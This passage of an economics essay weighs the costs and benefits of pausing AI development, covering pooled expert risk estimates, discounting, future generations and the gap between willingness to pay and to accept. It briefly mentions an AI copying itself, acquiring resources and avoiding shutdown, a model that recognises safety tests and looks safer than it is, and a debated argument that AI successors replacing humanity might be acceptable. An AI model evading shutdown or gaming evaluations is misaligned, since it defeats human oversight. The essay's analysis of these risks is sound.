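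Bostrom thinks the least harmful type of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer but adds the risks of bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international ban with effective inspections can last longest and is the hardest to evade. For the same reasons, it is the most likely to become permanent. Because leads are only a few months, a pause that relies on them is too short for most of the waits calculated above. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

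## Which probability of catastrophe should go into the sum?

A one-year worldwide pause has to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If the pause would cut that probability by a tenth, it breaks even when the probability without a pause is 7.6 per cent. Expert estimates fall both above and below that figure, and even the average for a single group of experts can be above or below it, depending on how an analyst calculates the average.

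### The latest estimates

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the group published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. AI Impacts asked, without specifying a time frame, how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

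The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The panel answered once assuming slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

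Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who wrote up the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament on human extinction from AI. The table has only medians for the panel and the tournament.

| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 5% | 16.2% |
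| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | – |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | The same | 2% | – |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38% | – |

Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and expected slow progress otherwise would put the risk by 2100 at 4 per cent. The panel's near-term figures are much lower. The median expert puts the risk by 2030 at 1 per cent with rapid progress and 0.08 per cent with slow progress.

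None of these outcomes exactly matches the AI catastrophe in the earlier calculations. Humanity could lose power and still survive, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive. An analyst who multiplies either probability by the value of all human lives may therefore overstate the loss. Forecasters presumably allow for the precautions they expect, though, so their probabilities may be too low for a spending model such as Jones's, which needs the risk with no safety spending. Jones cites survey means above 10 per cent but uses a baseline of 1 per cent, so his simulations are cautious on this point.

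Some much higher probabilities of catastrophe include far smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. They judged that 18 of these each had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody takes further action. But according to the University of Queensland (2026), a catastrophe in this study means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. At a VSL of $10 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so multiplying these probabilities by the value of eight billion lives would overstate the expected loss.

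### How far can anyone trust the answers?

People who volunteer an opinion about extinction may not be typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent among people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. The AI Impacts survey is much broader, but nine in ten of the people it invited didn't answer. If those who didn't answer would have averaged 2 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be under 4 per cent. The survey's mean could also be too low, since researchers at the leading AI companies publish less at the venues AI Impacts used and are probably underrepresented. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

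The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey, pointing out that the group assigned three versions of the extinction question at random and that the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent in 2023.

That answer works well for medians, but means are less stable. In 2023, respondents also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes of machines outperforming people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent when AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Using the lower mean in a cost-benefit analysis would make the same proportional cut in risk worth little more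 than half as much.

Ordinary people's answers can change far more with the answer format. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but they have no record of past extinctions to check their estimates against. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, calls 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and adds that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

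### Why the calculation needs a mean

Suppose an analyst thinks that one of five experts is right about the risk but has no idea which. Their estimates are 0.1, 1, 10, 25 and 90 per cent. Each figure has a one-in-five chance of being the true risk, so the analyst's overall probability of catastrophe is the mean, 25 per cent. If the most worried expert had said 30 per cent instead of 90, the mean would be 13 per cent. The median would be 10 per cent in both cases, even though safety would be worth almost twice as much in the first case.

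The drawback is that a minority can largely determine the mean. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, with some answers as high as 100 per cent. These figures imply that the quarter of researchers who gave the highest answers account for at least half of the mean. Some of them have presumably thought hard about the problem, while others may have written 50 per cent to mean that they had no idea. An analyst who discards high answers because they are high will underestimate the risk if any of them are right. A better filter is whether respondents gave consistent answers to different versions of the question.

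### Two ways to average

The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute found that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Rounding the sceptics' figure to 0.1 per cent, the ordinary or arithmetic mean is

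(0.1% + 20%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

Many forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 0.1 per cent becomes about 0.001 and 20 per cent becomes 0.25. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0158

This converts to a probability of about 1.6 per cent, roughly a sixth of the arithmetic mean. At a VSL of $10 million, a safety programme that removes one hundredth of the risk is worth about $3.4 trillion to Americans under the arithmetic mean and $530 billion under the geometric mean. The pause that removes a tenth of the risk passes the cost-benefit test at a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe but not at 1.6 per cent.

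The arithmetic mean suits a disagreement in which one side has the right picture of the world and the analyst can't tell which. The geometric mean is more natural when forecasters share a picture of the world but differ because each has made random errors in judging the strength of the evidence. It is also convenient because if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether forecasters update before or after pooling.

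The weakness of the geometric mean is that one extremely confident sceptic can largely determine the result. If the sceptic in the example said one in a billion instead of 0.1 per cent, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 60,000. If the sceptic said zero, the geometric mean would be zero. Hardly anyone has good grounds for a figure like one in a billion about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

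When forecasters roughly agree, it hardly matters whether their estimates are combined with a geometric or an arithmetic mean. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, pooled six estimates of the chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people within a decade. The estimates ranged from 10 to 30 per cent. Their geometric mean was 22 per cent, and the arithmetic mean would have been 23 per cent.

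Disagreement over AI risk seems to come much more from two different views of the world than from random error, so the arithmetic mean is the better choice for valuing safety. The analyst should report a range with it, because the mean still depends on how many sceptics and how many worried people the analyst asks.

### When the expected loss has no limit

Averaging works only if the average is finite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called a "dismal theorem" about climate change. He showed that if the probability of extreme losses doesn't fall fast enough as the losses get larger, the expected loss is infinite, and so is the amount people should pay to protect the future.

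A version of the argument uses the curve from Jones's growth model, in which a year of life scores 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. A year at today's average scores 6, and a year at a tenth of that consumption scores −3, a loss of 9. Each further tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss about ten times larger. The table multiplies these losses by two invented sets of probabilities.

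| Consumption falls to | Loss | Probability, slow decline | Expected loss | Probability, fast decline | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

If the probabilities decline quickly, the expected losses add up to about 0.1 however many rows the analyst includes. In what statisticians call a "fat-tailed" distribution, the probabilities decline so slowly that every new row adds another 0.1, and the total grows without limit.

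Weitzman then argued that ignorance itself produces fat tails. Even if the true probabilities decline quickly as outcomes get more extreme, people have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary. They can't rule out that the spread is much larger than it has looked so far. Allowing for that makes the probabilities they assign decline only slowly.

The simplest reply is that wellbeing has a lower bound. In the table, a person living on a hundredth of today's average consumption loses 99, but a person who dies loses only 6. The infinite total therefore comes from people who are alive but supposedly far worse off than the dead. If no loss can exceed 6, the slow column adds up to less than 0.07.

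The value of a statistical life sets a similar limit in money. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $3,400 trillion, so eliminating a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all is worth $3.4 billion. Weitzman accepted that such a limit makes the answer finite, but he worried that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. For the end of civilisation, that choice is close to a guess.

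William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these conditions imply that people would give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which nobody does. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending against asteroids and every other conceivable disaster, so it can't help us choose between them. Nordhaus added that governments can usually learn and change course before a climate disaster is complete. This point is weaker for AI, because a system that had escaped control might leave little time to respond.

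For human extinction, the bounded version seems right. The number of people alive and the probability of extinction are both bounded, so the expected loss is finite for anyone who counts only existing people and treats death as the worst outcome. Jones's large numbers don't rely on Weitzman's theorem, as the Australian Treasury lecture points out. The theorem would matter more to someone who feared outcomes much worse than death or who put no limit on the value of the future.

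### Why catastrophes don't add up

Governments face other dangers as well as AI, and they usually assess each programme separately. In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that this can give the wrong answer when the catastrophes are large. In their model, disasters strike at random and permanently reduce consumption. If the curvature of utility, θ, is 2, and people would give up a share w₁ of consumption for ever to remove one danger or w₂ to remove another, the share they would give up to remove both is w, where

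1/(1 − w) = 1/(1 − w₁) + 1/(1 − w₂) − 1

Suppose people would give up 40 per cent of their consumption to remove one danger and 20 per cent to remove another. They would give up only 48 per cent to remove both. Suppose also that removing the larger danger costs 20 per cent of consumption and removing the smaller costs 15 per cent. Removing either danger alone is worth the cost. But once the government has removed the larger danger, removing the smaller is worth only 13 per cent, which is less than it costs. This is because people expect to be richer without the larger danger, so an extra dollar of protected consumption matters less to them.

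If the disasters kill people instead of making them poorer, the interaction can go the other way. Preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less if a pandemic would have killed the same people anyway, so removing either danger makes removing the other more worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's figures of 3 per cent for pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war over a century. At those probabilities, this effect lowers the value of AI safety by at most about 8 per cent, even if those disasters would kill everyone.

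Analysts can ignore these interactions for small programmes, because a grant that lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point leaves people's expected wealth and survival almost unchanged. But a budget as large as the 15.8 per cent of GDP in Jones's baseline would change the value of every other protective programme, so governments would have to plan them all together.

### Rules that need no probability

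Some people conclude from all this that the probability should not go into a sum. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think advanced AI is a harder case still, because nobody can list all the possible harms, some of which no one has thought of. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and has to find out how often a new drug causes it.

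One rule for such cases is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of racing ahead is extinction and the worst result of a pause is a poorer decade, maximin favours the pause, whatever the odds. The precautionary principle is a looser family of rules. Its weak form allows governments to act without waiting for proof of harm. Its strong form requires developers to prove that a technology is safe before they use it.

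The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the strong form, because regulation creates dangers of its own and a rule against every uncertain danger would forbid both acting and not acting. He considers maximin defensible in a limited set of cases, where officials can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. For example, it is sensible for a homeowner to buy fire insurance without knowing the odds of a fire, because the premium is small compared with the loss of the house.

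Whether a pause fits these conditions depends mainly on what people would give up. If AI offered only more wealth, the case for maximin would be quite good, because the extra wealth would add little to wellbeing on Jones's curve. If AI offered centuries of healthy life, as Bostrom assumes, people would give up a great deal in a long pause but very little in a six-week one.

A harder objection to maximin is that either choice can lead to catastrophe. A world without superintelligence might suffer an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence could have stopped, and a badly enforced pause might let a reckless developer take the lead. If the worst outcome of both options is extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Its defenders can reply that only realistic outcomes should count, and that extinction is a realistic result of racing but a far-fetched result of pausing. That may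 well be true, but it is a judgement about probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

The Australian Treasury lecture accepts that Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to use, but warns that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would leave economists without a disciplined way to consider the scale of the loss. A reasonable compromise is to report the Green Book's switching value, which here is the break-even probability. Even many sceptics will agree that the risk is higher than one in a million, but if the break-even is 7.6 per cent, the analyst still has to deal with the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is.

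### What evidence would narrow the range?

Argument alone has done little to narrow the disagreement so far. In the *Roots of Disagreement* project, the two groups discussed the question for weeks and barely moved towards each other. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

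Experience may do more to change estimates of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gives a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70 per cent. Some panellists expect such warnings to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If a serious accident occurred and governments did nothing, those panellists would have good reason to raise their estimates.

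For harms that haven't happened, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For one exercise, the government asked them to price an attack with a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Keeping the teams independent should stop the writers from persuading the underwriters to accept a vivid but implausible scenario. The method would probably work better for AI-assisted attacks than for a loss of control over AI, where underwriters have little relevant experience.

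We could know the risk precisely and still not know how much a pause would lower it. Researchers in the December 2024 survey put the danger at 18 per cent on average, but they disagreed about which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34 per cent said faster, 34 per cent said slower and 29 per cent preferred the current speed. Developers could provide better evidence than another opinion poll by running the same safety tests before and after each delay and publishing how much the failure rate fell. These results would be measurements rather than opinions, although a model that recognised the tests would look safer than it is.

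## How much should people who do not yet exist count?

Every break-even for a pause so far, including the 0.76 percentage points for a year's worldwide delay, counts only people now alive. The impersonal view also counts people who might never exist. On this view, deaths during the delay matter just as much, but extinction is a greater loss because it would also prevent all future generations. A much smaller cut in risk can therefore justify the same pause.

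### The argument from astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what looks like an argument for developing technology faster. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second we delay settling the supercluster. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second. A utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible would seemingly have to put faster technology ahead of almost everything else.

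Bostrom then argues that this utilitarian should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve. An existential catastrophe, which wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly all of it. Suppose the good future would last a billion years. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of it, and adding one percentage point to the chance of losing everything would produce the same expected loss. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The number of stars doesn't affect this comparison, because doubling it doubles both losses.

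According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase to mean the loss from delay, but writers who now use it to argue for protecting the far future usually mean the loss from extinction.

The figure of 10 million years also holds only if waiting is safe, but other dangers could end civilisation in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates that the existential risk over the next century is about 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war, or roughly 0.03 per cent a year combined. If a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point justifies only about 30 years of waiting, because a longer wait would add more than one point of risk from the other two. A one-year pause then breaks even if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.03 percentage points.

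The earlier rule was to launch once the risk has fallen to m / (m + r). For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, m likewise changes from the yearly death rate to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Bostrom credits a model of this kind to Binder (2021). The table starts from a 20 per cent risk, as before.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's survival |
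|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 2 years | 6.5 years | 16 years |
| 5 years | 9.8 years | 32 years |
| 10 years | 10.2 years | 55 years |
| 20 years | 3.2 years | 89 years |

If safety research is quick, the two views differ by a few years on when to launch. If it is slow, existing people would do best to launch soon despite a high risk, while humanity would do best to wait for most of a century. Even the longest wait is far shorter than 10 million years, and it depends on the generous assumption that researchers keep making progress at the same rate for decades.

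Bostrom's 2026 paper compares superintelligence to urgent surgery, but his 2003 paper had already discussed the person-affecting view, which counts only people already alive. In the earlier paper, he says that extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which is terrible but comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. He also thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance that some of them will live to enjoy the new technology. People who hold the person-affecting view would therefore have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, while total utilitarians should always choose safety. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates that balance and leaves the impersonal perspective for future work. He doesn't retract the earlier argument, but the short pauses he recommends are only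 for people who hold the person-affecting view.

### How much can a government ask of people now alive?

Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future generations "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for those generations never to exist, then even a minuscule cut in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice by the present generation. A government acting on this argument could build self-sustaining underground colonies whose residents never leave, and pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small risk. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation would also deprive people of cures. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to impose these policies against voters' will.

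They propose instead that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add what living people would pay out of concern for others, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year towards humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. That would buy things that do little for people now alive, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it analysed rules on disabled access and considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

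A standard objection is that analysts who count our concern for other people's benefits should also count our concern for other people's costs, and the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for the refuges. This reply works less well for a pause, because much of the cost falls on other people alive today, whose friends and relatives care about that cost too.

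The amount people would pay can also change. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study in which 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Advocates of longtermism, the view that the far future deserves much more weight, can try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley think these advocates should not press governments to go beyond what people will pay.

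They also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations enormous weight, because the best safety measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending has steeply diminishing returns. That is plausible for spending but much less so for a pause. In the example where the risk halves every 10 years, existing people would end the pause after 10 years, when the risk is about 10 per cent. Waiting until year 55 would reduce it to less than half a per cent.

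Altruism worth $5 per person wouldn't cover the cost of those extra 45 years. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, the deaths during one year of worldwide delay cost about $100 trillion, or about $12,000 for each person alive. Modest concern for the future could still extend a pause a little, because close to the best date for existing people, the safety they gain from another month almost makes up for the deaths.

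### Adding one more generation

Adding a single future generation to Jones's model of safety spending nearly doubles the optimal budget, from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year. The added generation is the same size as the present one, and Jones values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. A catastrophe would therefore destroy roughly three times as much value. Across his simulations, the average optimum rises from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best budget is zero falls from 33.1 to 15 per cent.

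These budgets, like Jones's others, include only one year's cost. With all ten years included, the baseline optimum is zero if only existing people count and about 5 per cent of GDP if one more generation counts too. So on Jones's assumptions about risk and effectiveness, whether a government should fund a very large programme or none can depend on how much weight it gives to that extra generation.

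### Discounting a life a century away

Economists discount the future for two quite different reasons. One is growth. If people in 2126 are much richer than we are, an extra dollar will do less for them than it would for us. The other is pure time preference, which means caring less about wellbeing simply because it comes later. The usual formula adds the two:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the discount rate for money, ρ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's models. If ρ is 1 per cent, g is 2 per cent and θ is 1, then r is 3 per cent a year. The table applies both 1 and 3 per cent to a future life valued at $10 million.

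| Years ahead | Value today at 1% | Value today at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $6.1 million | $2.3 million |
| 100 | $3.7 million | $520,000 |
| 500 | $69,000 | $4 |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent, a life now is worth about 2.7 lives a century from now, and at 3 per cent about 19. But 3 per cent is the wrong rate for a life with a fixed value, because growth makes future dollars less useful without making future lives less valuable. If the VSL rises in line with income, it will grow from $10 million today to about $72 million in a hundred years. Discounted at 3 per cent, that is worth $3.8 million today, almost the same as $10 million discounted at 1 per cent. An analyst who applies the 3 per cent rate for money to today's VSL therefore undervalues future lives about sevenfold.

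That leaves pure time preference. People are often impatient about their own lives, and a planner who respects their choices has some reason to allow for it. But one person's impatience seems a much weaker reason to give less weight to someone else's death. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting of moral goods, though he isn't sure they can avoid it if our actions might affect infinitely many people. A low discount rate is easier to defend as an allowance for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the benefit, but Ord's risk estimates for dangers other than AI justify a rate of only about 0.03 per cent a year.

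Even a small pure time preference greatly weakens the argument from astronomical waste. Suppose the world's population and wellbeing never change, and that the number of people now alive falls steadily to zero over 80 years. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the entire future is worth 100 years of life at today's scale, and about 70 of those years belong to people not yet born, which is close to Jones's one extra generation. At 3 per cent, people not yet born account for only about 13 of 33 years.

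Discounting has just as large an effect on the case for a pause. If nearly everything of value comes after the launch, a one-year delay reduces its present value by about 1 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year. One percentage point of safety then justifies a delay of roughly a year, compared with 10 million years at a rate of zero. The safety gain needed to justify a one-year delay is slightly higher than the 0.76 points for existing people. Someone who counts every future generation but discounts their wellbeing at 1 per cent a year can therefore still favour only short pauses.

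### Would AI successors count?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks the usual moral case for delay is weaker than its supporters believe. He argues that they rely on the astronomical value of the future and treat the harm to people alive today as negligible. He considers delay reasonable for someone who thinks extinction is very likely, but thinks faster development is the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk below about 15 per cent.

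His second argument is that an impartial utilitarian, who doesn't care what species anyone belongs to, can't assume that an AI catastrophe would destroy the value of the whole future. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to enjoy the future, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might build a civilisation whose members had lives as valuable as ours. Barnett compares this to one generation replacing the next, though he agrees that the catastrophe would be terrible for the people who died. He suspects that many supporters of delay are really motivated by a preference for the human species.

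He also doubts that a very long delay would leave the future as good as before. People who fear that a small error in an AI's values would ruin everything should also worry about how human values might change over a million years.

The first argument makes a good point about costs, but the 15 per cent threshold is a mistake. Whether to wait depends on how fast the risk is falling as well as how high it is. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every two years, waiting about four and a half years is still best, even if only existing people count.

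The usual reply to the second argument is that Barnett offers no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. AI systems might not be conscious, or might care about things we would find worthless. Barnett answers that the uncertainty is symmetric, since an AI civilisation could also be far better than ours. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AI systems will not be conscious or will suffer, but says people rarely make that argument in detail.

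The uncertainty doesn't look quite symmetric, though, because we know that humans are conscious. If there is an even chance that the successors would feel nothing, they would have to be twice as well off as humans in the other half of cases for their expected welfare to match ours. Even if their civilisation were worth 99 per cent as much as ours, a catastrophe would still lose 1 per cent of an enormous future, so on Bostrom's undiscounted arithmetic, cutting its probability by one percentage point would justify a delay of 100,000 years. Waiting would also let humanity study whether AI systems are conscious before deciding whether to share the future with them, a choice that extinction would permanently rule out.

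Barnett's argument shows that "extinction" and "the loss of all future value" are separate claims, and an analyst who takes the impersonal view has to defend the second. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't require anyone to justify a preference for humanity. If people would pay for their grandchildren's world to remain a human one, the analysis counts that like any other preference.

### Where the two views agree

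On either view, a pause is a bad choice if researchers learn nothing during it, because people die and other dangers continue while AI becomes no safer. The timing of a pause also matters on both views. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a very late pause does harm, and because its model leaves out ordinary deaths, this result holds even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

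Neither view supports giving up superintelligence for ever if it could eventually be made safe and would bring the benefits its supporters expect. The danger that development never restarts, which Bostrom raises on behalf of existing people, is far more serious on the impersonal view. A 1 per cent chance that a pause becomes permanent could be as bad as a 1 per cent chance of extinction, if humanity can't reach a comparably good future any other way. A ban that ended after two centuries would be far less serious, though Ord's figures imply about a 6 per cent chance that something else would destroy humanity in that time. People who favour a pause for the sake of future generations therefore have a particularly strong reason to want a reliable way of ending it.

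A pause that lowers the risk enough to benefit existing people will usually benefit future generations as well, because a smaller risk reduction is enough to break even on the impersonal view, unless the analyst discounts heavily or gives AI successors nearly full weight. The delays Anthropic has announced and Amodei has proposed last from six weeks to two years. Whether a pause of that length is worthwhile depends much more on how quickly safety research reduces the risk than on how much future people count. The weight given to future people becomes decisive for proposals such as the open-ended ban on superintelligence, which could last decades beyond the launch date that would be best for people now alive.

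## Should we ask what people would pay for safety or what they would accept to bear the risk?

Jones's $100,000 is what an average American would pay to remove a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. But a company that launches a dangerous system exposes people to a risk, so an analyst could just as well ask how much they would want in return for bearing it. Economists usually treat the two amounts as equal when a risk is small. When it is large, they can differ greatly, and the choice between them can decide whether a safety programme passes a cost-benefit test. Asking what people would accept can also strengthen the case against a pause, because those who want AI soon could ask what they should receive for accepting the delay.

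### Why the two amounts differ

A person's wealth limits their willingness to pay (WTP) to avoid a risk, but not their willingness to accept (WTA) money to bear it. A nurse who earns $60,000 a year can't offer $5 million to escape a danger, however much she fears it, but she can turn down $5 million to face it.

For most goods this should hardly matter. In 1976 the economist Robert Willig worked out how far the two amounts could diverge when a price changes, and others later extended his result to changes in the quantity of something, such as clean air. Roughly,

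(WTA − WTP) / WTP ≈ e × WTP / income

where e is the percentage by which the good's value to a person rises when her income rises by 1 per cent. Take a coffee mug worth $6 to someone with an income of $50,000, and let e be 1. Her WTA should exceed her WTP by about 0.01 per cent, or less than a tenth of a cent.

Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1991 that the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up can be enormous if the good has no close substitute. A driver who loses a parking space can rent another, so he should accept roughly the rent as compensation. If a town loses its only lake, the residents can't buy a new one, and the compensation they would need could be many times what they could pay to prevent the loss. They could ask for that much without being confused or greedy, because nothing they could buy with the money would replace the lake.

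Other purchases are fairly good substitutes for avoiding a small extra risk of death, since a person could spend the compensation on a safer car and end up no more likely to die. But no purchase can offset a large risk, such as a one-in-five chance of dying within the next year.

### How large the gap becomes

The following example takes its inputs from Jones, but the calculation and its results are not his. Jones sets the curvature of utility, θ, at 2 and values the remaining life of an average American, who has about 40 years left, at 180 years of consumption. A year of life is then worth 4.5 years of consumption. Without discounting, a year's utility is

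5.5 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. A year at today's consumption scores 4.5, and death scores 0. (Jones's growth model gives 7 − 1/c because he values a year of life more highly there.)

Let p be a one-time risk of immediate death. To find her WTP, suppose she gives up part of her consumption every year for life and the risk disappears. She is indifferent when

5.5 − 1/c = (1 − p) × 4.5

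To find her WTA, suppose the risk stays and she receives extra consumption every year if she survives. She is indifferent when

(1 − p) × (5.5 − 1/c) = 4.5

As shares of today's consumption, the two amounts are

WTP = 4.5p / (1 + 4.5p)

WTA = 4.5p / (1 − 5.5p)

| Risk of death | WTP, share of consumption for life | WTA, share of consumption for life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
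| 5% | 18% | 31% |
| 10% | 31% | 100% |
| 15% | 40% | 386% |
| 18% | 45% | 8,100% |
| 20% | 47% | No sum is enough |

With consumption of $56,000 a year, she would pay about $2,400 a year to remove a 1 per cent risk and accept about $2,700 a year to bear it. Jones's $100,000, spread over 40 years, is $2,500 a year, which lies between the two, so the choice of question barely affects the answer at this level of risk. At 10 per cent, she would pay about $17,000 a year to remove the risk but want another $56,000 a year to bear it. Above about 18 per cent, she would refuse any offer, because even unlimited wealth can't raise a year's score above 5.5, and an 82 per cent chance of 5.5 is worth about 4.5, which is her score now.

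The 18 per cent limit comes from assuming that utility is bounded. With logarithmic utility and the same value of life, some sum would always compensate her. For a 10 per cent risk, that sum is 65 per cent of her consumption, and for a 50 per cent risk she would have to become 90 times richer. The 18 per cent limit also assumes that she can spread the money over her whole life. If she had to spend it all within one year, no amount would compensate her for a risk above about 0.55 per cent.

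A richer future raises both amounts. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a planner acting for society would pay at least 70 per cent of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10 per cent risk of extinction, compared with 31 per cent in the example. Their use of logarithmic utility explains little of the difference, since it would raise the example's figure only to 36 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would require a year of life to be worth about 12 years of consumption instead of 4.5, which is quite possible in a model where AI greatly increases growth and the planner looks far ahead. WTP can't rise much further because it can't exceed 100 per cent of consumption, whereas WTA has no upper limit.

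### What experiments have found

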